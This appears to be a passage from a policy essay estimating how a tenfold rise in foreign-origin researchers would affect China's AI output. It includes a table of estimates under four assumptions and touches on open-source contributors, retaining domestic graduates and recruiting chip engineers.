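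Foreign researchers can work with colleagues in China without moving there. Metz and Tan found that researchers in China and the United States still work together despite the political hostility. Two professors can develop an idea and write a paper over video calls, but they can't normally share a company's confidential training data or computing cluster. Chinese data rules and travel restrictions make close cooperation even harder.

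Open-source contributors help with the software around the models. vLLM, a popular free program for running language models, has developers in many countries. Chi and Xu report that Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to it, and Huawei's Ascend chips can now benefit from improvements that outside developers make for their own purposes. These volunteers can find bugs and make a released model run faster, but they don't decide how Moonshot or DeepSeek designs its next model, so they can't replace a senior researcher inside the company.

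### Ten times as many foreign researchers

If Ma and Yang had found ten times as many foreign-origin researchers in China (1,180 instead of 118), China would have had 5,236 elite researchers in the sample, 25 percent more than it did, and 23 percent of them would have been foreign. To reach that total, China would have needed to attract 1,062 more people, about as many as the United States employs from all foreign countries except China.

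The effect on China's AI output depends on what each newcomer adds and whether there are enough jobs and chips for everyone. The table shows this effect under four simple assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| The newcomers take posts that equally good Chinese researchers would have filled | about 0% |
| Output depends equally on people and chips, and the number of chips stays the same | about 12% |
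| Each newcomer adds as much as the average Chinese colleague, with enough chips for all | about 25% |
| Each foreigner adds three times as much as a Chinese colleague, with enough chips for all | about 70% |

The second estimate treats output as the square root of the product of people and chips, so 25 percent more people with the same chips give 12 percent more output. The last estimate uses Bernstein and colleagues' figures, which imply that an immigrant inventor in America contributed about three times as much as a native one. That ratio is probably much too high for China, because the immigrants who became American inventors were highly selected, while some of China's newcomers would be students.

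For conference papers, many of which need only modest computing power, nearly 25 percent seems plausible. For the largest models, 12 percent or less is more likely while chips are scarce. If Chinese companies caught up 12 percent faster, Raschka's gap of 93 days would shrink to about 83. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how the number of researchers affects the gap, but it suggests that this many foreign researchers would help China without putting it ahead.

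If Lee is right, this arithmetic leaves out a benefit. A thousand people from other scientific traditions might produce one idea as important as the transformer, which could matter more than a 25 percent increase in papers. They might also produce none, and nobody can sensibly estimate the probability.

China could gain as many researchers by keeping more of its own graduates. If it kept 89 percent of them, the U.S. rate for its own graduates, instead of 69 percent, it would have about 1,200 more researchers in the sample. They would need no visas or language lessons. That may be why Chinese recruiters put so much effort into finding returnees, although returnees would probably add less variety than foreigners.

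If chips are the main constraint on Chinese AI, recruiting an experienced foreign chip engineer could help more than recruiting another AI researcher. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked for the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung, became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2017 and led its development of more advanced manufacturing. Chip engineers rarely publish at NeurIPS, so even a large influx of them would hardly change Ma and Yang's count.
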